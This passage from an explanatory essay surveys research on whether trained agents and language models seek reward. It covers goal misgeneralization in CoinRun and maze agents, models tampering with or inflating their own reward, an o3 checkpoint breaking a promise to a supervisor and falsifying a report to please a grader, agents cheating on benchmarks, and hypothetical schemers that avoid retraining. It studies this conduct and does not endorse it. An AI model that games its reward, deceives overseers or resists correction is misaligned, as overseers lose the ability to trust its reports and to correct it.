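Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, were the first to demonstrate experimentally what Mikulik had imagined. Their networks are tiny by current standards. The best-known one plays CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. They trained the agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, with the coin always against a wall at the right-hand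 end, and then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agent still dodged the enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

This is *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its skill in a new situation but uses it to pursue something that merely coincided with reward during training. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) applies a test of intention to the same agent. If the agent ran right in order to get the coin, it should change course when the coin is directly in front of it. It carried on to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not its reason for running right.

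An agent that runs past the coin might still want reward and wrongly expect to find it at the end of the level, where it had always been. Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues makes this unlikely. PPO trains an *actor*, which is the policy, and a *critic*, which is a value function. The researchers showed the critic 950 images from different parts of levels, with and without a coin. Its value estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no noticeable difference.

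The critic had evidently learned to expect reward near the wall. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall permeable. An actor that sought the highest predicted reward should have stopped at the wall, or turned back after passing through it. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept going right.

| Part of the system | What it favors |
|---|---|
| Reward function | Touching the coin |
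| Critic | Being next to the end wall |
| Actor | Moving right |

The actor ignored what the reward function rewarded and ran past the point where the system's own estimate of reward was highest. It is hard to see how its goal could be reward. This refutes the claim that training by reward always produces an agent whose goal is reward. But the network has no memory and processes one frame at a time, so it could hardly have had a concept of a reward signal. The result is therefore weak evidence about systems that have one.

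### Right, yellow or cheese

Identifying the agent's actual goal is harder. Langosco and colleagues admit that goals other than "move right" could explain the original result, such as "go to a tall wall that faces left". The permeable wall counts against that goal, but not against a simple habit of heading right whenever nothing is in the way.

In another of their experiments, a mouse learned to find a yellow line in a maze and was then given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which suggests that it was seeking yellow things. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents on a simpler version of the maze and found a different explanation in how digital images encode colour. Yellow is made from a red channel and a green channel, so a network can learn to spot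 a yellow line through either one. When they tested 100 agents on a green line and a yellow gem, many preferred the line and others the gem. With plain black backgrounds, the agents split about evenly between a red line and a green one.

These agents were trained identically except for the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the training levels. They all seemed to want yellow lines, but by chance some had learned to look for red and others for green. The color channel an agent used accounted for only about half of the variation in how the agents chose between a yellow gem and a red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 512 agents to find a white line. Just one of them strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still moving competently, and nobody could have predicted that agent's goal from its reward function.

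In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that controls a simulated mouse. Langosco and colleagues had trained it with the cheese always in the top-right part of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. In about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between them, predicting from three measures of distance whether it would reach the cheese was 82% accurate, compared with 71% for always guessing that it would. The mouse was more likely to go to cheese that was closer in a straight line, even when the walking distance was the same. So the network seems to have at least two goals, and its surroundings affect which one it acts on.

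Mini and colleagues then found that 11 of the 128 channels at one stage of the network track where the cheese is. When they raised just one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage, in one of these channels, the mouse often headed for the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. They also replaced the activity of the 11 channels with their activity from other mazes. This changed the mouse's most likely move at the point of choice in 40% of mazes when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place.

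This is better evidence of a goal than running toward cheese would be, because it identifies something in the network that represents the cheese's location and steers the mouse. But moving the actual cheese redirected the mouse more reliably than any edit did, so the network must have other ways of seeking cheese that Mini and colleagues did not find.

### A means that became an end

In the most interesting of these experiments for the question of terminal goals, the agent needs a key to open each chest, and only opening chests earns reward. Langosco and colleagues trained it on mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it on mazes with twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen,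 which only showed the keys it was already carrying.

In training, keys were a means to opening chests. An agent that wanted them only as a means would have stopped collecting them once it had enough, just as the decider with the sick sister would stop wanting to inject penicillin that didn't work. Langosco and colleagues suggest that keys were easier to learn about because the agent came across them more often than it earned reward. If they are right, a network can come to pursue an instrumental goal for its own sake because it learned that goal first or more easily.

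### How much contrary evidence it takes

Training corrects such goals if it includes enough situations in which they fail. Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin in a random place in 2% of CoinRun levels made the agent much more likely to go for the coin.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove a result that explains why small percentages matter. Suppose a mouse can earn at most 1 in a maze, and the cheese is away from its usual corner in a share α of the mazes. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses reward only in those mazes, so its average reward is at most α below the best possible. Real training also stops somewhat short of the best possible average, say by ε. If α is no bigger than ε, for example if α is 1% and ε is 2%, training can end with a mouse that always runs to the corner, because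 its losses are too small for training to rule it out.

In two of the games Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested, mice kept pursuing the wrong goal until about 10% of training levels exposed it. In the third game, the threshold was about 1%. The researchers also tested methods that keep choosing levels where the current policy falls furthest short of the best possible score, so a mouse that runs to the corner gets more and more mazes with the cheese somewhere else. In theory this eliminates the wrong goal. It usually helped in the experiments, but it failed when the revealing levels were too rare to turn up or when the method misjudged the best possible score.

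Old goals can also survive further training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find objects such as red crosses, most of them in two stages with a different object in each. They then tested every agent on all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, most of which it had never seen. Each agent's choices were consistent enough that a single score per object predicted which one it preferred in about 90% of held-out pairs. But the agents did not simply prefer whatever resembled their latest goal.

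Brown and Young explain this with a small model that follows the same kind of policy gradient as the trash robot's single weight. Each feature, such as "red" or "cross", has a value, and an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training raises the values of the current goal's features until the goal's total value reaches a ceiling. Suppose the ceiling is 4 and the agent learns all features equally fast, although in the experiments it learned crosses fastest and black slowest.

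| Training | Red | Black | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red crosses | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Red crosses, then black crosses | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Black crosses only | 0 | 2 | 2 |

After the first stage, a black cross is already worth 2 because it is a cross. The second stage needs to add only 2 more, which it splits between "black" and "cross". "Red" keeps its value because nothing in the second stage penalizes it. Although this agent was last rewarded for black crosses, the model predicts that it would choose a red ring over a black ring about 73% of the time. In the actual agents, old values also persisted, shared features grew stronger, and new features gained less than they would have on their own. The order of training mattered less overall, since a version of the model that ignored it fitted the agents' choices nearly as well.

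### Reward always coincides with itself

Training could correct each of these wrong goals by including situations where it failed, but it can't correct the goal of getting reward this way. Engineers can teach a mouse to prefer cheese to the corner by moving the cheese, because the reward follows the cheese. They can't teach the trash robot to prefer a clear floor to the reward signal the same way, because in any training situation that separates the two, the robot that picks the signal gets the reward.

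Turner's critics similarly argue that because clearing floors correlates only imperfectly with reward, a robot that does whatever it expects to earn reward will do at least as well in training as one that cares about floors, and better whenever the reward function is wrong. Training should then gradually favor the reward-seeking robot, provided that it understands its situation well enough to predict its reward.

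How quickly this happens depends on how often the reward function is wrong. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' bound applies here too, with the signal replacing the cheese and the clear floor replacing the corner. If a sensor wrongly registers trash on one night in 1,000, a robot that cares about floors loses at most 0.1% of the reward it could have earned, and training may never correct that. If the sensor fails on one night in five, the robot could lose 20%. Even then, training might only teach it to linger near the broken sensor, which it can learn to do without wanting the signal.

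One reply in the discussion of Turner's essay is that it matters what an agent comes to want before it encounters a faulty reward. After its first few successes, the agent might want to do the task, to get reward, or both. If it mainly wants to do the task, and can foresee that a faulty reward would change it, it might avoid situations where the reward is faulty. The critics assume that the agent runs into the faults and learns from them.

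### Planners and learned values

In September 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO. Agents that plan may behave differently, and Herd and others expect capable planners to pursue reward.

Many planners score imagined futures without using the reward function. AlphaZero mostly scores imagined positions with a learned value function, and uses the actual result only when its search reaches the end of a game. A planner considering a new microscope design can't look up the design's reward, because nobody has written a reward function that covers designs that are only imagined.

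When the value function forecasts reward incorrectly, the planner pursues the forecast rather than the reward. A planner guided by the CoinRun critic would have gone to the wall and stayed there. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) notes that improving such a planner's model of the world could make matters worse, because it would pursue the wrong goal more competently.

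With enough experience the forecast might match reward exactly, but this again requires the agent to explore nearly everything in a world that doesn't change. An agent that forecasts well could also give the wire a high score without ever having touched it, if its value function has learned to respond to reward itself and its model of the world includes the wire. So whether a planner wants reward depends on what its value function responds to.

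Herd thinks that people do pursue reward but are bad at it. On this view, someone who imagines entering Nozick's experience machine pictures their grieving family so vividly that this outweighs all the pleasure to come. A better reasoner would add up the future rewards correctly and be more likely to get in. This is a clear prediction, but Herd gives no evidence for it. Herd also treats the family's grief as an error in the calculation, but anyone who cares about their family for its own sake would say it belongs there.

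### Researchers and learners that never stop

Even if trained policies don't want reward, the people who train them want them to score well. Researchers keep algorithms that earn a lot of reward and discard those that earn little. One of Turner's readers suggests that this makes the whole process, including the researchers, a reward maximizer. The same reader points out that Langosco and colleagues needed only a mouse good enough to study, and expects that a stronger algorithm would produce one that looks more like a real cheese maximizer.

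As researchers improve training, policies get closer to the best possible score. This should eliminate goals that lower reward in training, but it can't remove a goal that has no effect on reward. If the coin is at the right-hand end of every training level, an agent whose goal is to run right earns as much reward as one whose goal is to get the coin, however good the algorithm is.

The CoinRun agent had also stopped learning when Langosco and colleagues tested it. If its training had continued with the coins in random places, it would sometimes have touched one by accident, and over many levels reward would have trained it to go for coins. An agent that never stops learning needs reward, or something like it, to tell its successes from its failures. Reward keeps correcting such an agent, but its policy need not aim at reward at any point. The same is true of the woman in Byrnes's picture,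 whose desires the demon keeps editing.

An agent that can direct its own learning is a harder case. Predicting which skill will earn more reward would help it decide what to practice next. The computations that make such predictions would then come just before many of its successes, so by step 1 of Turner's own argument, reward would strengthen them.

Turner has since accepted a similar point about language models. The essay's question about blue walls assumed that a network has no particular thoughts about reward when its training by reward begins. But a language model has by then already trained on a lot of human writing, including descriptions of how engineers train language models. In 2025 Turner wrote that the original answer had overlooked this. Turner added that such a model could have thoughts about reward from the start, and that training on human feedback "may well reinforce such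 thoughts".

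## Language models that must choose between the grader and the user

Engineers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, and only later train it with reward. The text includes textbooks on reinforcement learning, news stories about AI systems that cheat, and arguments about whether such systems want reward. Unlike the agent that ran past the coin, a language model can explain what a reward signal is and guess what will earn reward.

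The reward usually comes from a *grader*, an automated process that scores the model's outputs. For a programming task, the grader may run tests on the code. For a conversation, it may be a second network that predicts how people would rate the reply.

Knowing about reward isn't the same as wanting it, just as Byrnes can read about cocaine without being drawn to it. But the knowledge gives training something to strengthen. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of asking itself what the tests probably check, and that it passes 70% of the time when it asks and 50% when it doesn't. By the formula for the trash robot's single weight, the average push toward asking is 0.01 × 0.99 × (0.7 − 0.5), or about 0.002. That is small, but it is 20 times the push toward the reward wire, which the robot touched only once in a million steps. The push also grows as the thought becomes more common, reaching 0.05 when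 the model asks half the time. And the question is useful in every task with a grader, whereas a trick for sorting lists helps only with sorting. (These numbers are invented.)

OpenAI's reasoning model o3 seems to have thought more about evaluation as its training went on. In 2025 Apollo Research, a British AI safety organization, and OpenAI compared two *checkpoints*, or saved copies, from early and late in a run of reinforcement learning meant to make the model more capable. The share of transcripts in which the model wrote explicitly about being in an evaluation rose from 2.0% to 20.6%. This increase doesn't show what the model wanted. Similarly, a student who studies the marking scheme may care about the mark, or about the job it leads to, or may only be trying to work out what the question means.

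### Why cheating doesn't reveal a motive

Current models cheat, some far more than others. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. One of its benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that, averaged over 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

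We can't infer from these rates whether reward motivates Gemini more than it motivates Astra. Gray Swan counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that undermines that goal, or crosses a boundary. In one run, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. It may have been trying to get a good score, or it may have been trying to free space without considering whose file it was. A low rate is also ambiguous, because a model that cared only about its score would rarely cheat if it expected the grader to catch and punish cheating.

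In 2025 Turner replied to people who thought that cheating by language models had refuted the 2022 essay on reward. Turner says that "reward hacking" has meant two things since at least 2016. One is *specification gaming*, in which a model scores well through an unintended solution, such as writing the expected test answers into its code instead of a working function. The other is trying to increase the reward signal for its own sake, such as by overwriting the function that computes it. Turner thinks that nearly everything researchers have observed is specification gaming. A model could learn such a trick much as the CoinRun agent learned to run right, because reward followed the trick.

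Reading the model's written reasoning doesn't settle the matter. Turner lists four things that "to get higher reward, I should do X" might reflect:

- The model is using "reward" loosely to mean doing well.
- It is imitating the way AI systems reason in the text it has read.
- It wants reward as a means to something else.
- It wants reward for its own sake.

A model's reasoning can also leave out reward when reward produced the behavior. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained a small open model to follow a written set of rules, including one against helping people cause serious harm. They then rewarded it for answering harmful requests in a particular form. It learned to do so nearly as often as a model that had never learned the rules. In its reasoning, it argued that the rules didn't apply before 92% of its harmful answers, compared with 34% for the other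 model. The first model had followed its rules in the same situations before it was rewarded for breaking them, but someone reading these transcripts might conclude that it cared about the rules and had misunderstood them.

### Models that can set their own reward

A more direct test is to give a model control over its reward. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways, then gave it access to the code that computed its reward. Anthropic reported 45 edits to that code in 32,768 trials, while Turner gives the figure as 8 in 33,000. Both rates are far below 1%, even though the reward function was plainly broken and the earlier tasks had encouraged the model to exploit such flaws. Turner counts this low rate in favor of the 2022 essay. The point is fair for that model, but today's models are much more capable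 and have had far more reinforcement learning.

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) gave models a much easier way to control their reward. They trained two small open models to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and write one-sentence summaries of news articles. In one condition, the model graded its own answer from 0 to 1, and that grade was its reward. In another, it graded itself the same way, but the reward came from an outside measure of accuracy. In a third, it received the outside reward without grading itself.

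Africa and Ting first prove that an agent that maximizes reward would always inflate its grades. If honest work earns an average of at most *r*, which is less than 1, each honest step earns the agent at least 1 − *r* less on average than giving itself a 1. If *r* is 0.8, the difference is at least 0.2. The discount rate makes no difference, because the agent can give itself a 1 on every later step whatever it does now.

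The models behaved as the proof predicts, especially on summaries. When one model's own grade was its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. With an outside reward, both were about 0.20. Africa and Ting measure *grade inflation* as the average grade minus the average accuracy. On summaries it reached 0.92 when the grade was the reward and 0.55 when it wasn't, so more than half of it was ordinary overconfidence. Inflation was much lower for film reviews, about 0.20, because the right answer is clearer there. The other model still got 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades.

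This is good evidence that models in training will learn an easy route to reward, but weak evidence that they wanted reward. The grade is a few characters of output, and training strengthens whatever output comes before a high reward, so a model would learn to write "1" even if it had never learned that the number was its reward. One could test whether the trained model wants reward by convincing it that high grades now lower its reward. A model that wanted reward would start giving itself low grades, while one that had only formed a habit would go on writing "1".

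### Two copies with opposite beliefs

The largest study of this question works by changing what a model believes about its reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a paper from Apollo Research and OpenAI published that July, define reward-seeking by how much a model's behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards. In outline, they proceed as follows:

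1. They choose a feature of computer code that has no effect on whether the code works, such as single or double quotation marks.
2. They generate about 4,600 documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which OpenAI's grader rewards double quotation marks. They generate as many again in which another authority, such as users, wants single ones.
3. They train one copy of the model on all these documents, and a second copy on documents that reverse both preferences.
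4. They give both copies the same programming tasks, without mentioning anyone's preferences, and count the quotation marks.

The result is a *contrastive gap*:

gap = (rate of double marks when the grader wants double) − (rate of double marks when the grader wants single)

If the first copy uses mostly double marks in 70% of its programs and the second does so in 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favor. A model that ignored both authorities would have a gap near zero, and one that sided with users would have a negative gap. The documents describe only what each authority wants. If they also described what AI models do, a model might just imitate the models it had read about.

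Each copy has to learn about two authorities because a model that learns about only one may assume that the other agrees. In early trials with only one authority, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style. It reasoned that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. In the same way, a model might follow the grader's preference to please the user. It can't be doing that if it has learned that users want the opposite.

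Højmark and colleagues also tried stating the preferences in the prompt, which takes far fewer resources. Models often moved toward the grader's preference, but some recognized the stated conflict as a test and reasoned about which choice the testers wanted. The size of the gap also depended on where in the prompt the conflict appeared, and ranking checkpoints by gap size didn't give a consistent order.

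For most comparisons, Højmark and colleagues express the gap in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), because percentages understate changes near 0% and 100%. A rise of nine percentage points adds 0.36 to the log-odds when it starts at 50% and 2.40 when it starts at 90%.

### Checking the measurement on models with known targets

Nobody knows o3's goals in advance, so a surprising result might only mean that the method is faulty. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, each to please a different authority: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the gap always favored the authority that the version had been trained to please. In the comparison between the grader and users, for example, the version trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 points in the grader's favor on one feature.

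The method did less well with the user-pleasing version, which still leaned slightly toward the grader on three other sets of tasks, though less than the original model had. This version had also learned its new target least thoroughly. A harder criticism to answer is that brief training on examples may give a model only a superficial preference, so success here doesn't guarantee that the method can find a deep one.

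The best check used two models that Redwood Research had trained by reward on programming tasks, until both learned to cheat by altering the tests. On one feature, averaged over the three opposing authorities, the gaps in the grader's favor were:

| Model | Before the training that taught cheating | After it |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

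The documents never mentioned the tricks these models had learned, and the choice of code style had nothing to do with those tricks. Learning only a trick for passing tests would not explain why a model adopted the grader's preferred style. In gpt-oss-120b, cheating seems to have come with a more general tendency to do what the grader rewards. The smaller change in Kimi K2.5 is consistent with Redwood's impression that it had absorbed the training less strongly. Kimi may also have been less responsive to an OpenAI grader because another company made Kimi.

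### The promise to the supervisor

Højmark and colleagues then studied four checkpoints from o3's capabilities training, before any safety training. They trained 36 copies of each, covering three features of code, six pairs of authorities and both directions of each conflict. The gap in the grader's favor, averaged over 14 sets of tasks, grew from the early checkpoint to the late one, whether the other authority was users, the leadership or a fictional European law. The gap changed comparatively little when neither authority was the grader, so the model hadn't simply become more responsive to anyone's wishes.

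A separate experiment tested honesty instead of code style. The model had to finish a programming task with a tool that only administrators could use. To become an administrator, it had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool. Some copies had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty. Others had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each group broke the promise.

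| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In log-odds, the gap rose from about 0.75 to 4.2. The late checkpoint went against the leaders in both conditions, breaking its promise when they wanted honesty and usually keeping it when they didn't. Its honesty therefore depended heavily on what it thought the grader rewarded. A second experiment, in which the model could avoid trouble by falsifying a report to a regulator, produced the same pattern.

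The late checkpoint broke the promise nearly 87% of the time before it had seen any documents. Learning that the grader rewards finishing hardly changed its behavior, while learning that the grader rewards honesty changed it a great deal. The simplest explanation is that the model already assumed that the grader rewarded finishing, which is a reasonable conclusion from training on tasks with tests.

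The late checkpoint mentioned the documents more often in its reasoning, so the rise might only reflect better recall of them. Højmark and colleagues checked this by keeping only the transcripts in which the model correctly recalled an authority's preference. Few early transcripts met this condition, but the gap in code style still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997 for each opponent of the grader. It also grew among transcripts of similar length, so longer reasoning can't explain it.

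*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a simpler test on the same model, in which the prompt asks for an odd or an even number but also contains a label that seems to reward the other kind. The late checkpoint followed the label more often than the early one did, whether the label said "reward", "score" or "grade". It didn't follow labels that said "cost" or "loss", so it wasn't just following any hint in the prompt. It also worked out a label written in a programming language known for being hard to read. Researchers measure "wanting" in rats partly by effort, and by that standard the late checkpoint wanted to know what the label said. But it may have read the label as part of a puzzle that someone had set it.

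### How far the result extends

The results above come from one training run of one model, on fairly short tasks that mostly involve programming, and the o3 checkpoints had not gone through safety training. The released version of o3, which had, followed the reward label less often than the late checkpoint. GPT-5.5, which had also been through safety training, still moved toward the grader's preference when a user's message stated the conflict, by 17 points when the conflict was with users and 5 when it was with the leadership. But those results come from the prompt-based method, which Højmark and colleagues consider a poor measure.

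*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried to repeat the study on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published copies from before and after its reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. This was one person's project for a training course, and the method is hard to get right. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times, and they warn that finding no effect in a new model might only mean that the documents hadn't worked. Even so, this is the only other known attempt, and its result counts against a general claim that reinforcement learning makes language models seek reward.

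Evidence from inside other models is easier to reconcile with the o3 result. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8 describes a monitor that read the network's internal activity during training and found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. Anthropic also found that Claude Fable 5 internally represented tasks that were easier to exploit differently from those that were harder to exploit, and that the difference grew during training. When researchers suppressed the representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward.

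The Fable 5 result resembles the maze mouse experiment, in which editing the part of the network that tracked cheese changed where the mouse went. The result shows that the idea of a grader influences what the model does. But the model could use that idea to work out what the task requires, as a student uses a marking scheme. As Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of their study, Anthropic's results concern awareness of graders and don't measure reward-seeking directly.

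### Turner's predictions

In a 2025 reply, Turner concedes that a language model could come to want reward more easily than the 2022 essay suggested, because it knows about reward from the start and has read many stories in which clever AIs pursue reward, which it may imitate. Turner also now thinks it would be easy to deliberately make a language model put reward first, perhaps just by telling it to.

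Turner still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a "reward optimizer" on its own. The prediction fails if someone publishes a system that meets three conditions:

- Given a clear choice, it takes more reward without completing the task over completing the task without more reward, more than 70% of the time and in many kinds of task.
- It came to do this through standard reinforcement learning, and not because someone told it to maximize reward or trained it on examples of doing so.
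- It tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by tampering with the reward function or deceiving whoever assigns the reward, instead of just finding an unintended solution.

A second prediction is that reward won't produce such a system without help from stories about AI. Refuting it would also require evidence that those stories weren't responsible, such as the same result in a model that had never read about AI.

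The 87% in the promise experiment is above Turner's threshold, but the model broke its promise in order to finish the task, so it never had to choose between the task and the reward. The choice of quotation marks didn't require that either, since the code works both ways. In both cases, the grader's approval conflicted with what the leadership wanted, and the model sided with the grader. That is worrying for a developer, but it isn't the same as leaving litter on the floor to get the reward signal. The number experiment comes closer, because the model gives up the only thing the prompt asks for. However, it covers only one kind of task, and the model doesn't interfere with how the reward is computed.

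Each of the other pieces of evidence has a different weakness. Anthropic's 2024 model did alter its reward function, but very rarely, and after training that led up to it. The models that graded themselves raised their own reward, but their setup gave them nothing else worth learning, and they may not have known what they were doing. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Anthropic Deliberately Trained an Extremely Misaligned, Reward-Seeking AI* that Anthropic has since set out to make a reward-seeker, but a model built for this purpose can't show what ordinary training does by itself. So neither prediction has failed so far.

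The third condition is strict, however. A model might value its score above everything else and never touch the reward function, because it has no access to it or because pleasing the grader already works. Such a model would fit the definition of a reward optimizer in Turner's 2022 essay, which requires only that the agent reliably choose reward over the task. Turner acknowledged in 2025 that there was no experimental evidence about reward optimization without tampering. The study of o3 now provides some, and it makes the first two conditions seem easier to meet than they did then.

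### Goals that only resemble reward

Højmark and colleagues deliberately leave open why a model follows the grader. It might value the grader's approval for its own sake, or it might want approval only so that nobody changes it before it can pursue something else. In an analysis for Redwood Research, Alex Mallen adds other possibilities, which he groups as *fitness-seekers*. "Fitness" here means being the kind of system that training and developers keep. Systems that earn high reward are usually kept, so a system that wants reward and one that wants to be kept will tend to behave the same way during training.

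One kind of fitness-seeker wants reward for the current episode. If engineers score a robot once for cleaning and again for honestly reporting what it missed, these count as two episodes. A robot with this goal might clean carelessly wherever the sensor can't see and then report every spot it missed, because by then only the second score matters to it.

An *influence-seeker* wants to go on shaping how the AI behaves, and will give up reward if it has to. The algorithms themselves can favor this goal. Suppose one plan earns 100 once in 50 tries and nothing otherwise, while another always earns 1. A system that wants reward picks the first plan, which earns 2 on average. But algorithms such as PPO limit how much a single success can change the policy. If a reward of 100 counts for no more than a reward of 3 would, training strengthens the first plan by an average of 3/50, or 0.06, per try,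 and the second by 1. A system that cared about being strengthened would pick the second. (These numbers are invented.)

A *schemer* also wants to stay in use, but only to pursue a long-term goal of its own. Mallen suggests that a schemer could turn into an influence-seeker if training never gives it a reason to think about that goal. That part of its reasoning might fade, leaving it wanting to stay in use as an end in itself. Similarly, the agent that hoarded keys came to collect them whether or not there were chests to open.

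These systems would respond differently to the honest tests mentioned earlier. Suppose developers truthfully offer a trash robot full control of its score and tell it they will retire it if it sets the score to the maximum.

| What the robot wants | Does it take the offer? |
|---|---|
| Reward for this episode | Yes |
| Continued influence on how the robots behave | No |
| A long-term goal that it can reach only by staying in use | No |
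| Clear floors | No |

If a robot accepts the offer, that is strong evidence about its goal. A robot that refuses might have the goal the engineers intended, but it might also be an influence-seeker or a schemer. Refusal can therefore rule out reward as the main goal without showing that the robot cares about floors. Mallen also worries that if developers retrain every system that accepts, they will end up with one that has learned to refuse regardless of its goal.

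The contrastive gap doesn't distinguish these systems either, because all of them except the robot that wants clear floors have a reason to do what the grader rewards. Their behavior might differ more when there is probably no grader. Suppose a robot values a unit of signal at 5 and a clear room at 1, and it can either clean a room or trip a faulty sensor that might send the signal. If it thinks there is a 10% chance that the sensor is connected, tripping it is worth 0.5, less than a clear room, so the robot cleans. But some fitness-seekers might act as though they were always in training, because that habit has no downside during training. Such a robot would value tripping the sensor at the full 5 and would trip it even after the engineers had disconnected it.

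Readers of the number experiment disagreed about which kind of system the late o3 checkpoint was. One argued that it must have wanted reward for the episode, because a schemer or an influence-seeker would not reveal itself for so small a gain. Another replied that the model had little to lose, because it had been through only capabilities training and developers were unlikely to undertake expensive retraining over a wrong number in a toy problem. The model's reasoning did not settle the question, because it went back and forth at great length about what the testers wanted it to think. The second reader concluded that nobody can yet tell whether a real model like this one wants reward as an end or as a means.

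## Utility functions fitted to choices

Another way to study a system's goals is to record its choices and fit a utility function to them. Economists have long done this with people, and more recently researchers have done it with language models. The method is relevant to the third claim behind "agents want reward", that an agent's goal is whatever utility function describes its choices.

### What the utility theorem proves

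In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when an agent's preferences can be written as a utility function. Their theorem covers *lotteries*, which give outcomes with known probabilities. Bowling and colleagues explain its four conditions with an apple, a banana and chocolate:

- *Completeness*: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
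- *Transitivity*: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- *Independence*: an agent that prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to the same flip between a banana and chocolate.
- *Continuity*: if the agent ranks a banana between an apple and chocolate, some lottery over the apple and the chocolate is exactly as good as the banana.

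An agent meets all four conditions if and only if some utility function ranks every lottery, by expected utility, in the agent's own order.

To build the function, we can give chocolate a utility of 0 and an apple a utility of 1. If the agent is indifferent between a banana and a 70% chance of an apple (with chocolate otherwise), the banana gets 0.7. Multiplying every utility by 10 and adding 5 gives chocolate 5, the banana 12 and the apple 15. The banana's utility still equals the lottery's expected utility, since 0.7 × 15 + 0.3 × 5 = 12. The function is unique except for its scale and zero point, like temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Claims that an apple is twice as good as a banana, or that one agent wants an apple more than another does, therefore have no meaning.

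The theorem doesn't separate means from ends. An agent that wants an apple only to bake a pie assigns a utility to getting an apple, just as an agent that likes apples for their own sake does.

### A description of choices or a cause of them

Economists and philosophers disagree about what a utility function fitted to choices refers to. On one view, it summarizes the choices, so "the apple has more utility" means only that the agent would choose the apple. On the other, it measures the agent's evaluations of outcomes, which cause the choices together with the agent's beliefs.

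Mistakes are the best argument for the second view. A woman who puts salt in her coffee, thinking it is sugar, doesn't prefer salty coffee. We can infer her preferences from her choice only if we know what she believed, and that is a claim about her mind. Defenders of the first view can reply that an economist needs no theory of minds to predict how many people will buy coffee at a higher price, and that the theorem is about preferences only, not what produces them.

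The first view is workable, but if "more utility" just means "chosen", utility can't be the reason for the choice. The view also has trouble with the unwilling addict, who keeps buying the drug but wishes to be cured, because the purchases fit one utility function and the wish fits another. Someone who says that a machine acts *because of* its utility function needs evidence of a corresponding mechanism inside the machine, or at least evidence that the function predicts kinds of behavior that weren't used to fit it.

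### When reward can express a preference

Bowling and colleagues apply the theorem to whole histories of what an agent observes and does. If preferences between lotteries over histories meet the four conditions, we can define the reward for each step as the change in utility it causes. That reward may depend on everything that happened earlier, whereas engineers normally use a *Markov* reward function, which depends only on the latest step.

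To get a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition. Putting the same step in front of two histories must multiply the gap between them by a discount γ that depends only on that step and lies between 0 and 1. All five conditions hold if and only if utility has the form

u(step, then history) = r(step) + γ(step) × u(history)

Suppose one history is worth 10 and another 4, and the trash robot must first cross a corridor with a reward of −1 and a discount of 0.9. The histories are then worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 and −1 + 0.9 × 4 = 2.6, so the gap shrinks from 6 to 0.9 × 6 = 5.4.

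Someone who prefers coffee to tea, but doesn't want two coffees in a row, violates the fifth condition. After one coffee she would rather have tea, and a discount between 0 and 1 can't reverse a preference. Her preference can be expressed if each step includes what she drank last.

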